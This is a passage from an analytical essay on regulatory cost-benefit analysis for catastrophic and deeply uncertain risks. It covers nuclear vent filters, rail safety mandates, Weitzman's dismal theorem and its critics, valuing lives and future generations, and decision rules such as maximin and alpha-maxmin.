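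On 19 March 2013, the commissioners ordered the stronger vents but not the filters. Macfarlane (2013), who chaired the commission, told members of Congress in a letter that the staff would spend a year preparing the technical basis for a rule on filtering, with a final rule due within four years. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear reports that the vote was 4 to 1 against ordering filters immediately, with Macfarlane in the minority. The vents had also failed the numerical test, with benefits of about $0.8 million per reactor against a cost of $2 million, so the commissioners were evidently willing to override a negative result when the sum was small.

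The staff changed their minds two years later. *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (Satorius, 2015) reported that a more detailed model gave a lower frequency of core damage from a long power failure, and that pumping in water from outside would protect the containment in many accidents. An individual's risk of fatal cancer was already less than a tenth of NRC's safety goal, so a filter could not count as a substantial improvement. The staff still wanted a rule writing the vent and water measures into the general regulations, but in August 2015 the commissioners stopped that too, by a vote of 3 to 1 according to Markey's office (2015). An NRC page reproduced in *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (Kearney, 2017) confirms that the rulemaking ended there, though the 2013 vent order remained in force.

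The commissioners had good reason, on these figures, to refuse the filters. The best estimate was against the filters by a wide margin, and better modelling widened it. But the 2015 model excluded sabotage and terrorism because nobody had a frequency for them, which amounts to setting their probability at zero. The safety goal also measures individuals' risk of death, so it gives no credit for a filter's largest benefit outside the plant, which is keeping land usable. People can protect their health by moving away from contaminated land, but they still lose their homes.

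Operating experience will not show whether the estimated frequency was right. The 31 reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licences, or 775 reactor-years in total. If the best estimate is correct, there is a 98 percent chance that none of them will have such an accident in that time. If accidents are ten times as likely, the chance is still 86 percent. All 31 reactors would have to run for nearly 500 years without such an accident to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the frequency is below 1 in 5,000 a year for each reactor.

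In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption, used in these calculations, that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. Dropping that assumption would remove much of the health benefit of a filter, because Satorius found that long-term exposure to low doses accounted for most of the cancer risk. It would not have changed the result in 2012, when public health made up less than a quarter of the benefits and the filter failed the cost-benefit test even with them included.

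### Train crashes and the accident record

Railways have many more accidents than reactors, so regulators can estimate the benefit of a rail safety device from past crashes it would have prevented. This is simpler than modelling sequences of failures, but it works well only for the kinds of crash that happen often.

In September 2008, a commuter train hit a freight train in Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. Within weeks, Congress required railways to install positive train control on many of their main lines. The system brakes a train automatically if the driver ignores a red signal or goes too fast. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated the rule's benefits largely from past accidents and found that its costs were far higher. It still issued the rule in 2010 because the statute required it to.

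A hypothetical example shows how much such a record can miss. Suppose a network has had ten preventable crashes in 20 years, with an average loss of $20 million. A device that prevents them all would save $10 million a year. Suppose also that about once in 200 years, a crash that the device would prevent releases poisonous gas in a city and kills 1,000 people. At a VSL of $10 million, that is a loss of $10 billion, or an average of $50 million a year. Preventing this loss accounts for five-sixths of the device's true benefit, yet there is about a 90 percent chance that the 20-year record contains no such crash.

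The record can also make the risk look too high. If the gas release fell within those 20 years, an analyst who averaged the losses would put its cost at $500 million a year, ten times too much. This is a serious danger because governments tend to write safety rules just after a disaster. If an analyst averages losses over a period chosen to include the disaster that prompted the rule, the rule will look better than it is.

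In 2015, two years after a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, the Transportation Department required electronic brakes on certain long trains carrying flammable liquids. Electronic brakes act on all the cars almost at once, while ordinary air brakes take effect one car after another. Congress ordered further tests and a new analysis. In the new analysis, the costs exceeded the benefits, and the department repealed the requirement in 2018.

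An estimate based only on American derailments leaves out Lac-Mégantic. To include it, analysts must decide how many years of rail traffic, in how many countries, to spread the loss over. They must also judge whether electronic brakes would have prevented the disaster, which is doubtful because the train rolled away after its crew had parked it for the night. The repeal is therefore easier to defend than the size of the disaster suggests, although an oil train that derails at speed in a town could do as much harm, and electronic brakes might help in that case.

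The case against the train control mandate is stronger if the analysis counts only ordinary collisions, which are common enough to estimate from the record what the system would save. The mandate's defenders need to show that the record omits a much larger loss. In the invented example, a device costing $100 million a year still fails the cost-benefit test after the analyst adds the gas release, because its benefits are only $60 million. The device would pass if the release happened once in 100 years, a rate that 20 years of records could hardly rule out.

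## Heavy-tailed losses and the value of preventing a society-wide disaster

In the railway example, one gas release accounted for most of the device's benefit, but the analyst knew how much the release would cost. For some disasters, nobody knows how large the loss could be, so the average loss may depend on the upper limit the analyst sets on losses.

### When the cap sets the answer

Suppose that whenever a certain kind of disaster happens, the chance that the loss exceeds x billion dollars is 1/x, for any x above 1. Half of these disasters cost less than $2 billion, and 99 in 100 cost less than $100 billion. To find the average, the analyst adds up the chances of exceeding each level of loss, from zero to a cap of M billion dollars, and treats anything larger as a loss of M. The first billion contributes 1, because every disaster costs at least that much, and the rest contributes the natural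 logarithm of M:

average loss = 1 + ln M

With a cap of $1 trillion, the average loss is $7.9 billion. Raising the cap a thousandfold, to several years of world output, increases the average to $14.8 billion. If the chance of a loss exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as 1/√x, the cap matters far more because the average is 2√M − 1, where M is the cap and both amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Chance that the loss exceeds x billion dollars | Average, cap of $1 trillion | Average, cap of $1,000 trillion |
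|---|---|---|
| 1/x² | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 1/x | $7.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| 1/√x | $62 billion | $2.0 trillion |

The 1/x and 1/√x distributions are heavy-tailed: extreme losses become rare so slowly that they dominate the average. (Economists often say "fat-tailed", and many apply the term to all three rows.)

Suppose that a disaster of the 1/x kind happens once in 100 years on average, and that the $50 million rule from the earlier examples would halve its frequency. The rule would save about $40 million a year under the lower cap and $74 million under the higher one, so it passes the cost-benefit test only under the higher cap. Experience is little help in choosing between the caps, because only one in 1,000 of these disasters would cost more than $1 trillion.

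### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this difficulty arises whenever a disaster could ruin a whole society and people have little experience of anything like it. He called this result the dismal theorem. He sets consumption today at 1 and compares it with C, consumption about two centuries from now after subtracting all damage. The logarithm of future consumption, Y = ln C, is zero if consumption doesn't change and a large negative number if society is ruined.

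His first premise is that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the usual formula, the value of that extra unit, called marginal utility, is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If η is 2, losing half of consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much, and losing 99 percent makes it worth 10,000 times as much. Marginal utility rises without limit as consumption nears zero, and when η is 1 or more, total utility also falls without limit.

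The second premise is that people know the general shape and centre of the distribution of Y but not its spread, which they have to estimate from a finite number of observations, n.

Weitzman's third premise is that, before seeing any data, they assign larger spreads a lower probability, but one that falls only as a power of the spread, s^(−k). He defends this by arguing that a decision should not depend on the units of measurement.

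To forecast Y, people must average over every spread that the data still allow. The resulting mixture of bell curves has a heavy tail, unlike a single bell curve with a known spread. The probability of an extreme Y shrinks only as a power of its size, |Y|^(−(n+k)), while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as Y falls, as e^(−ηY). Suppose n + k is 10 and η is 2. Moving from Y = −10 to Y = −20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely but the extra unit about 485 million times more valuable. The product of probability and value keeps growing as Y falls, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. More data make the probability shrink faster, but no finite amount of data makes the expected value finite.

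Taken literally, this means society should give up nearly everything it has to secure a little more consumption in the future. Weitzman did not recommend that. He set a floor on consumption, derived from something like a VSL for civilization, and showed that the answer grows without limit as that value rises and the floor approaches zero. The floor serves the same purpose as the cap M, and nobody knows where to set it.

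For climate change, Martin Weitzman combined 22 studies and added an allowance for gases released from thawing soils. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude".

### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, whose climate model was among those criticized, objected in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, that the utility formula has absurd implications. If deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion, then under the formula society should pay however small the probability of impact, even at 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive.

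Nordhaus also thought the climate figures were too high. Weitzman had averaged the 95th-percentile estimates from separate studies, but if the studies contain any independent evidence, an analyst should pool them first, which gives a less spread-out estimate. Nordhaus used an ice core covering 400,000 years to derive an upper limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which removes the infinity. But Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature does not usefully limit the harm, because nobody knows what such temperatures would do to people.

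Nordhaus then looked for heavy tails in economic history, using changes in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per head fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of the observations. The chance of a deeper fall shrank as a power of its depth, with an exponent he took to be about 3. He concluded that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, higher than economists normally observe.

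That threshold appears too high. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c³, the average of c^(−η) becomes infinite once η reaches 3. His estimates for the very largest falls gave an exponent of about 2.3, which would put the threshold inside the usual range for risk aversion of 1.5 to 4. These figures are also weak evidence about a disaster that hits every country, because they describe single countries whose neighbours could still trade with them and send aid.

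His point about policy matters more for regulation. The theorem concerns the total expected loss, but a rule's benefit is only the part of that loss it prevents. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their cost would be irrelevant to the choice of policy. In the 1/x example, a rule that stopped every disaster costing less than $100 billion, but no larger ones, would save an average of $4.6 billion per disaster, whatever the cap.

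The tail of a loss distribution can also matter a great deal when the expected loss is finite. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less. People routinely insure against events with a probability below 5 percent.

Robert Pindyck of MIT accepted that the distribution might have a heavy tail but rejected the assumption that an extra unit of consumption could have unlimited value, because zero consumption usually means death, and people put a very large but finite value on avoiding death. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. In his model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its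 normal level, so 10°C of warming cuts it by 91 percent. He then chose a temperature beyond which the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising. With risk aversion of 2, his formulas give the following average values for an extra unit, where 1 is the value of a unit today.

| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Consumption left | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17 percent | 10.4 | 7.9 |
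| 10°C | 9 percent | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5 percent | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | – | 13.0 | infinite |

With the limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the heavy-tailed one does, because it assigns more probability to warming of 2°C to 4°C. Pindyck is therefore right that a heavy tail does not by itself justify a stronger policy. But the values in the heavy-tail column more than double as the limit moves from 5°C to 20°C, and the evidence does not establish which limit is correct.

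### Weitzman's answer and Millner's analysis

Weitzman (2011) centered his answer on that sensitivity in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He called infinity a "side show". Critics can remove it by limiting utility, cutting off the distribution or imposing a value of a statistical life (VSL), but the result then depends on details of the cut-off that nobody can defend.

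Under the standard formula for climate damage, warming of 10°C costs 19 percent of world output. If output grows at 2 percent a year and the warming arrives in two centuries, people would be about 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to cutting annual growth from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. But physiologists' estimates of the limits of human heat tolerance suggest that with warming of 11°C to 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could at times kill a person within about six hours. The formula was designed for small temperature changes, and economists extended it to large ones for convenience.

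Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who considers a thin and a heavy tail equally likely should lean towards the heavy one, much as a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance should probably buy it. This is a reasonable argument for doing more, but it does not establish how much more. He acknowledged that the argument also applies to the remedies, since carbon dioxide buried underground, for example, might escape.

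In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner sorts the objections to the theorem. Some critics point out that it concerns the value of the first tiny sum that society saves for the future. Even if that value is infinite, the value of saving more may fall to an ordinary level once society has saved a sensible amount, because future people then have at least that much to live on. Millner replies that nobody can guarantee that future people will receive that amount. Spending to cut emissions changes the odds of disaster, but ruin may remain possible however much society spends.

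He shows when the problem survives. Suppose that at high temperatures the probability density of warming shrinks as T^(−g) and consumption shrinks as T^(−γ). Expected welfare is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With γ at 2, as in Nordhaus's model, and g at 2, as in one published distribution of warming, η must be below 1.5 to avoid an infinite result. With the steeper damage function that Weitzman preferred, where γ is about 6.7, η must be below 1.15. Economists often set η at 2, so standard climate-economics formulas can produce the infinity without exotic assumptions. But the infinity depends on temperatures that no physicist would consider possible, so it is better evidence that the formulas are flawed than that spending should be unlimited.

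Millner agrees with the objection to the utility function. A broader family of functions gives finite answers even with heavy tails, and for plausible values the tail then has little effect on policy. But someone still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society, and surveys of individuals may not settle that question. He shows that social welfare can fall without limit even when each person's utility has a lower limit, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total even if they are a vanishingly small minority.

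The 2003 circular, which predates the debate, gives US agencies little guidance on these questions. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposed adding a passage on catastrophic risks. Agencies would still calculate costs and benefits, but they would have to examine heavy tails and give a full written justification whenever the result depended on a very small probability of a very large loss. They would have to disclose the cap they used, though the passage would not tell them where to set it.

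### Several catastrophes at once

Even if an analyst has a sound estimate of what a society would pay to avoid each catastrophe, adding the estimates can produce an impossible total. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes and a society that would pay 10 percent of its income to avoid any one of them if it were the only threat. Adding these figures implies that the society would pay 120 percent of its income to avoid all 12.

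Ian Martin and Pindyck worked out how to combine such sums in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Suppose that society pays by giving up a fixed share of consumption for ever, that the catastrophes strike independently, and that risk aversion is 2. If society would pay a share w to avoid one catastrophe on its own, the benefit of avoiding it is

1/(1 − w) − 1

The total that society would pay to avoid several disasters is found by adding these benefits, not the shares. A share of 10 percent corresponds to a benefit of 0.111, so avoiding 12 such disasters has a total benefit of 1.333. That total corresponds to a share of 57 percent, which is what society would pay to avoid all 12.

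A policy can also pass a cost-benefit test on its own but fail when considered alongside another policy. Suppose society would pay 50 percent of consumption to avoid catastrophe A and 20 percent to avoid catastrophe B, and the policies that prevent them cost 20 percent and 15 percent. Each policy looks worthwhile on its own. Combinations of policies can be compared by adding 1 to the total benefit and multiplying the sum by the share of consumption left after paying for them. A higher score is better.

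| Policy | 1 + benefits | Consumption left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 100 percent | 1.00 |
| Prevent B only | 1.25 | 85 percent | 1.06 |
| Prevent A only | 2.00 | 80 percent | 1.60 |
| Prevent both | 2.25 | 68 percent | 1.53 |

Society should prevent A and accept the risk of B. With A prevented, people can expect to be richer, so the damage from B would hurt them less.

But catastrophes that society leaves unaddressed make the future poorer, which raises the value of preventing any particular one. Pindyck expects the limit on income to outweigh this effect unless there are few catastrophes. These interactions matter for programmes that would take several percent of national income. They do not change the result for a rule that costs $50 million a year in an economy of many trillions, so an agency can reasonably assess such a rule on its own.

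### Where the value of a statistical life stops working

Economists estimate the VSL from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job. For large risks, multiplying the VSL by the probability of death soon gives more money than people have. Weitzman showed this with a deliberately rough calculation. A VSL of $10 million is 200 times an income of $50,000, so removing a 1-in-20 chance of human extinction would be worth ten years' income to each person.

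The utility function in his 2009 article gives a more realistic answer. With risk aversion of 2, a person whose VSL is λ times their yearly income would pay a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of that income to remove a chance q of dying. The payment is almost equal to q times the VSL when q is tiny, and it approaches but never exceeds the person's whole income when q is large.

| Chance of death removed | VSL multiplied by the chance | Payment from one year's income of $50,000 |
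|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,300 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $33,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $500,000 | $45,000 |

One person facing a large risk might borrow, or pay over many years. A whole society is less able to do this, because the lenders face the same risk. Insurance fails too, because no company could pay if everybody claimed at once.

But the size of a disaster does not by itself make the VSL unusable. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by 1 in a million. Each person's risk falls by 1 in a million, which is worth $10 at a VSL of $10 million. For about 340 million US residents, that comes to $3.4 billion. This ordinary use of the VSL already justifies far more spending than critics of cost-benefit analysis might expect. The economist Charles Jones reasons similarly about AI, as do Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley.

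The $3.4 billion figure does not include what people would pay to keep their country, their culture or their descendants in existence, and their willingness to pay for their own safety is a poor guide to that amount. Weitzman suggested that a VSL for civilization might be 1,000 times yearly consumption, compared with about 100 times for a single life. At that value, and with risk aversion of 2, society would pay 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 1-in-200 chance of extinction. He offered no evidence for the higher number, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could support it.

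### Risk aversion, distance in time and whose losses count

Risk aversion hardly affects the value of preventing an ordinary disaster. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, losing a share L of consumption is 1/(1 − L) times as harmful as the dollar loss alone implies. For the $100 billion disaster in a country that consumes $20 trillion a year, the adjustment adds half of 1 percent. The multiplier is 2 if a disaster destroys half of consumption and 10 if it destroys 90 percent. With a coefficient of 3, the multiplier for a 90 percent loss is 55. Adding up dollar losses is therefore reasonable for most rules but can badly understate the harm from the collapse of an economy.

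Other choices change the value of the policy that cuts the chance of universal death by 1 in a million. Every row of the table uses a VSL of $10 million, and the last two rows include about 130 million births a year for the next 1,000 years.

| Whose lives, and when the disaster would happen | Value of the policy |
|---|---|
| US residents, now | $3.4 billion |
| US residents, in 100 years, at 3 percent | $177 million |
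| US residents, in 100 years, at 7 percent | $3.9 million |
| Everyone alive, now | $82 billion |
| Everyone alive and future births, births discounted at 3 percent | $125 billion |
| Everyone alive and future births, undiscounted | $1.4 trillion |

Discounting a benefit at 7 percent for a century removes nearly 99.9 percent of its value. The discount rate partly reflects an expectation that future people will be richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them. A disaster that impoverished them would remove that reason for discounting. Analysts who expect incomes to grow may also raise the value of a statistical life over time, which offsets some of the discount.

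Uncertainty about the discount rate raises the value of distant benefits. If the right rate is equally likely to be 3 percent or 7 percent for the whole century, the average of the two present values is about $90 million, compared with $26 million at the average rate of 5 percent. Over longer periods, the average depends more and more on the lower rate, because the present value at the higher rate is already close to zero. Weitzman, who had worked on this effect years earlier, saw the unknown discount rate as another reason to distrust precise answers about distant catastrophes. The 2003 circular lets US agencies test a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

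US agencies report losses to foreigners separately. Including those losses multiplies the value of preventing the disaster by about 24, because roughly 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. The increase would be smaller if the analyst used lower VSLs for poorer countries. If the disaster reduced output instead of killing people, the increase would be closer to fourfold, because the US economy is about a quarter of the world's.

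Future people have the largest effect on the value of preventing a disaster if the analyst counts their lives without discounting. Ethicists disagree about whether to count them. Phillips-Robins notes that some researchers think human extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills most people but allows recovery, because extinction also prevents all later lives. The VSL gives no direct support for this view, since people who do not exist cannot pay to reduce their risks. According to Millner, the climate models in this debate implicitly rank outcomes by average welfare, so a smaller population is not a loss in itself. He prefers a rule under which an additional life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a critical level, and finds that this rule gives catastrophes less weight.

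## Choosing a rule when no probability can be given

All of these calculations multiply a loss by a probability. An agency must decide whether to adopt the rule even when credible estimates of that probability differ by a factor of 1,000, as in the earlier example of deep uncertainty.

### OMB's advice and Farber's criticism

In the 2003 Circular A-4, OMB accepts that an agency may be able to describe scenarios but not estimate how likely each one is. The agency may then present results for a range of plausible scenarios, with any information that helps readers judge which is most likely. If the uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion about net benefits, the agency should consider more research before it regulates. It may also list waiting for better data as an alternative, although OMB warns that delay has costs too.

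Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who headed OIRA under President Obama, sees a problem with this advice. He observes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that an agency can hardly weigh the costs and benefits of delay without the information it is waiting for.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, criticized OMB for not explaining how to develop scenarios or what to do with the results. An agency could comply by presenting three scenarios and doing nothing further with them. OMB expanded the guidance on uncertainty in its 2023 draft revision. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared that draft with the older text. OMB has since revoked the 2023 circular, so Farber's criticism again applies to the guidance in force.

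Farber says good practice in building scenarios includes pooling experts' independent judgements, extending existing trends and reading the same data under different assumptions. He would also like agencies to share standard scenarios, as climate scientists do. The UN's climate panel has one set of scenarios for how societies might develop and another for greenhouse gas concentrations, and researchers combine the two. Shared scenarios would let readers compare rules and make it harder for an agency to pick a disaster that suits its rule.

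Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, use a technique called robust decision making. They use computers to test a policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, redesign it to cope with them and test it again. They aim for a policy that performs well across a wide range of futures, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one. The technique suits dikes and water systems, whose behaviour engineers can model, but a regulator facing a new technology may have no model to use.

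In Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*, Farber offers new wording he drafted for OMB. Under this wording, an agency that could not quantify a likelihood with confidence would have to say so, explain why the outcome matters to the rule, summarise the credible evidence and give its own evaluation. Farber adapted these requirements from the rules on environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already knew. Unlikely catastrophes would count as long as credible science supported them and the analysis was not "pure conjecture".

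### Maximin, regret and the weighted method

Once an agency has its scenarios, it needs a way to choose between options. Under maximin, it finds the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, it works out how far each option could fall short of the choice that would have been best in hindsight, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall, or "regret". The weighted method, known as alpha-maxmin, scores each option on its worst and best outcomes together:

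score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. A value of 1 gives maximin, and a value of 0 gives maximax, under which the agency looks only at best outcomes.

Suppose a rule costs $50 million and prevents a loss of between zero and $1 billion. With the rule, the outcome is always −$50 million. Without it, the worst outcome is −$1 billion and the best is zero. If the worst outcome has weight α and the best has weight 1 − α, the score without the rule is −$1 billion × α. The agency should adopt the rule if α exceeds 0.05.

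Now suppose that the unregulated technology might instead produce a $2 billion gain, which the rule would also block. The score without the rule becomes $2 billion − $3 billion × α, and the agency should adopt the rule only if α exceeds about 0.68.

| Method | Possible loss only | Possible loss or $2 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Adopt | Adopt |
| Weighted, α = 0.8 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Weighted, α = 0.5 | Adopt | Reject |
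| Minimax regret | Adopt | Reject |
| Maximax | Reject | Reject |

In the first case, an agency's maximum regret is $50 million if it adopts the rule and $950 million if it does not, so an agency that wants to minimise its maximum regret adopts the rule. When the possible gain is included, the maximum regret from adopting the rule rises to $2.05 billion, so the same agency rejects it.

The agency may also be able to redesign the rule. If a new version removed the same loss but blocked only a quarter of the gain, α would need to exceed only 0.37. If it blocked none of the gain, the threshold would be 0.05, as before.

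Most safety rules make the worst case less likely without removing it, which is a problem for both maximin and the weighted method. A disaster and a quiet year are each $50 million worse with the rule than without it, so an agency that compares only the worst and best outcomes will never adopt such a rule. Phillips-Robins therefore objects that maximin is useless against pandemics, because no policy can rule one out.

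Agencies can avoid this by comparing expected losses under each of the rival probabilities, as Farber's weighted method does. For the $100 billion disaster, the rule gains $450 million a year if the probability is 1 in 100 and loses $49.5 million a year if it is 1 in 100,000. The agency should adopt the rule if α exceeds about 0.10. If the highest credible probability were 1 in 500, α would have to exceed 0.50. The result depends heavily on the ends of the range, so a regulator who cannot set bounds cannot use the method.

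Economists have also built more general models. In one by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the decision maker gives a weight to each possible probability distribution and then adjusts for their dislike of not knowing which one is right. Farber finds this model hard to apply, because a regulator in deep uncertainty is unlikely to be able to supply those weights.

### Sunstein's precautionary principle for catastrophes

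Most versions of the precautionary principle call for action against serious threats before anyone has proved how likely they are. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) criticizes the strongest version, which places the burden of proof on those who create a potential risk. It argues that this version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because all of them carry some risk, and that it therefore leads "in no directions at all".

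Sunstein then defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), based partly on the difference between known and unknown probabilities. He also argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and that politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed a separate principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators who lack information pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later.

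Farber describes versions of the catastrophe principle that range from mild to strict. The mildest requires regulators to take even highly unlikely catastrophes into account, which an expected-loss calculation already does. A stricter version adds a margin of safety, much as people do when they buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its price. A regulator willing to pay 20 percent more than the expected loss would adopt the running example's $50 million rule at a probability of 1 in 1,200, rather than the usual break-even point of 1 in 1,000. Under the strictest version, regulators select the worst case and try to eliminate it.

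The strictest form is maximin, and Sunstein takes his conditions for using it from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought it made sense when people cannot assign probabilities, care very little about what they might gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If they didn't know the odds, most people would presumably take the second. Gardiner argues that climate change meets Rawls's conditions, since the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable compared with the potential damage.

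Sunstein doubts that such cases are common and would look first at the sizes of the outcomes. Suppose that allowing a technology, rather than banning it, could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. An agency following maximin must ban it. Under the weighted method, the agency would ban it only if α, the weight on the worst outcome, were above 0.995, which is a good reason to prefer that method here.

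### Objections about cost and about the choice of α

Maximin ignores the cost of a precaution as long as it is smaller than the harm from the disaster. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other dangers that are extremely bad and up to 90 percent likely. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the dangers that will probably strike. Defenders can reply that Rawls's conditions rule out maximin in such a case. But maximin then applies only where the choice is already easy, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, and it doesn't help with the expensive precautions that regulators mostly argue about.

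Economists also object that maximin implies infinite aversion to risk. In Phillips-Robins's example, a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious hidden defect, and a regulator following maximin must reject it. Sunstein answers that the objection fails when there are no probabilities, although he concedes it may hold when regulators know a probability is small. The heart drug example gives a small, known probability, so it is a poor test of maximin under deep uncertainty.

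A regulation can have its own worst case. Research on new pathogens might cause a pandemic or provide the tools to stop one, and Phillips-Robins concludes that a regulator cannot use precaution to decide whether to allow the research. This is a fair criticism of the strong precautionary principle, but maximin still gives an answer unless the two worst cases are equally bad. That answer depends on which disasters the analyst thought to include. In the worked example, suppose that blocking the technology might leave society without a defence worth $3 billion in a later emergency. The worst outcome is then −$3.05 billion with the rule and −$1 billion without it, so an agency following maximin must reject the rule. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) adds that a technology may also offer "miracles", which are small or unknown chances of extraordinary gains.

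Critics can also call α arbitrary. The law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, consider maximin and maximax equally rational and the choice between them "rationally arbitrary". Any value in between seems no easier to justify. Farber replies that α is a value judgement, which elected or appointed officials should make openly. They would have to decide which best and worst outcomes are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic to be in balancing them. Legislators, journalists and reviewers higher up in government could then follow their reasoning.

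That is an advantage over a value judgement hidden in a technical model. But an agency that picks α separately for each rule can nearly always find a value that gives the answer it wants. The method would restrain agencies only if OMB fixed α, or a narrow range for it, in advance. Even then, an agency could influence the result by assuming a larger worst-case loss. In the worked example, raising the largest possible loss from $1 billion to $10 billion lowers the required α from 0.05 to 0.005.

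### Whether a probability is always available

Phillips-Robins rejects the premise behind all these methods, that some risks can't be given a probability. Policymakers have to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and he argues that every choice contains an implicit bet on the odds. The economist Milton Friedman likewise thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Someone who takes the New York subway to work evidently thinks the chance of an attack on it that day is small, even if they insist that nobody can know the chance. Supporters of this view also point out that if a person's betting odds break the laws of probability, an opponent can combine bets so that the person loses money whatever happens (the Dutch book argument).

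The worked example partly supports Phillips-Robins. An agency that sets α at 0.06 makes the same choice as one that believes there is a 6 percent chance of the $1 billion loss and a 94 percent chance of no loss.

Sunstein replies that choices can reveal beliefs without showing that the beliefs have any basis. An observer could also infer probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Sunstein doubts that anyone has better grounds for giving a probability of catastrophic harm from AI.

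He also does not accept the old advice to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The result depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. If the worked example has one disastrous scenario and one harmless one, equal weights give an expected loss of $500 million, and the rule is clearly worthwhile. With 20 harmless scenarios instead of one, the expected loss falls to about $48 million, and the rule no longer covers its cost.

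In a classic experiment, people choose between betting on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls and betting on one with red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most prefer the known urn whichever colour they must bet on. This is inconsistent, because the unknown urn cannot be both less than half red and less than half blue. Farber thinks the same caution may be reasonable outside the laboratory, because when two models of a problem disagree completely, both may be wrong, and the true outcome may be one that neither includes.

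Phillips-Robins accepts that people estimate probabilities badly, but points out that precautionary rules of thumb suffer from the same biases, and he wants policymakers to make better estimates. He also objects that versions of the precautionary principle limited to plausible threats still rely on probabilities, because a regulator who dismisses a threat as implausible has judged its probability. He is right that nobody can keep probabilities out of these decisions entirely. But a probability inferred from an agency's choice cannot justify that choice, so the agency still needs some other reason for the probability it uses.

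The disagreement matters less if complete ignorance is rare, as Sunstein believes it is. Regulators can often say that a probability lies between, say, 1 and 5 percent, and sometimes every value in the range supports the same decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the agency can adopt it without choosing a method. Sunstein has no formula for the hardest cases, and he admits that his essay's closing paragraphs might be considered a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists. He would take strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting is unwise, and accept that some of them may prove excessive.

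### What agencies have done

The maximin rule had played no formal role in American regulatory policy when Sunstein published *Maximin*. Farber recommends adding the weighted method and robust decision making to OMB's guidance, but does not describe any federal regulation that an agency has decided by either method.

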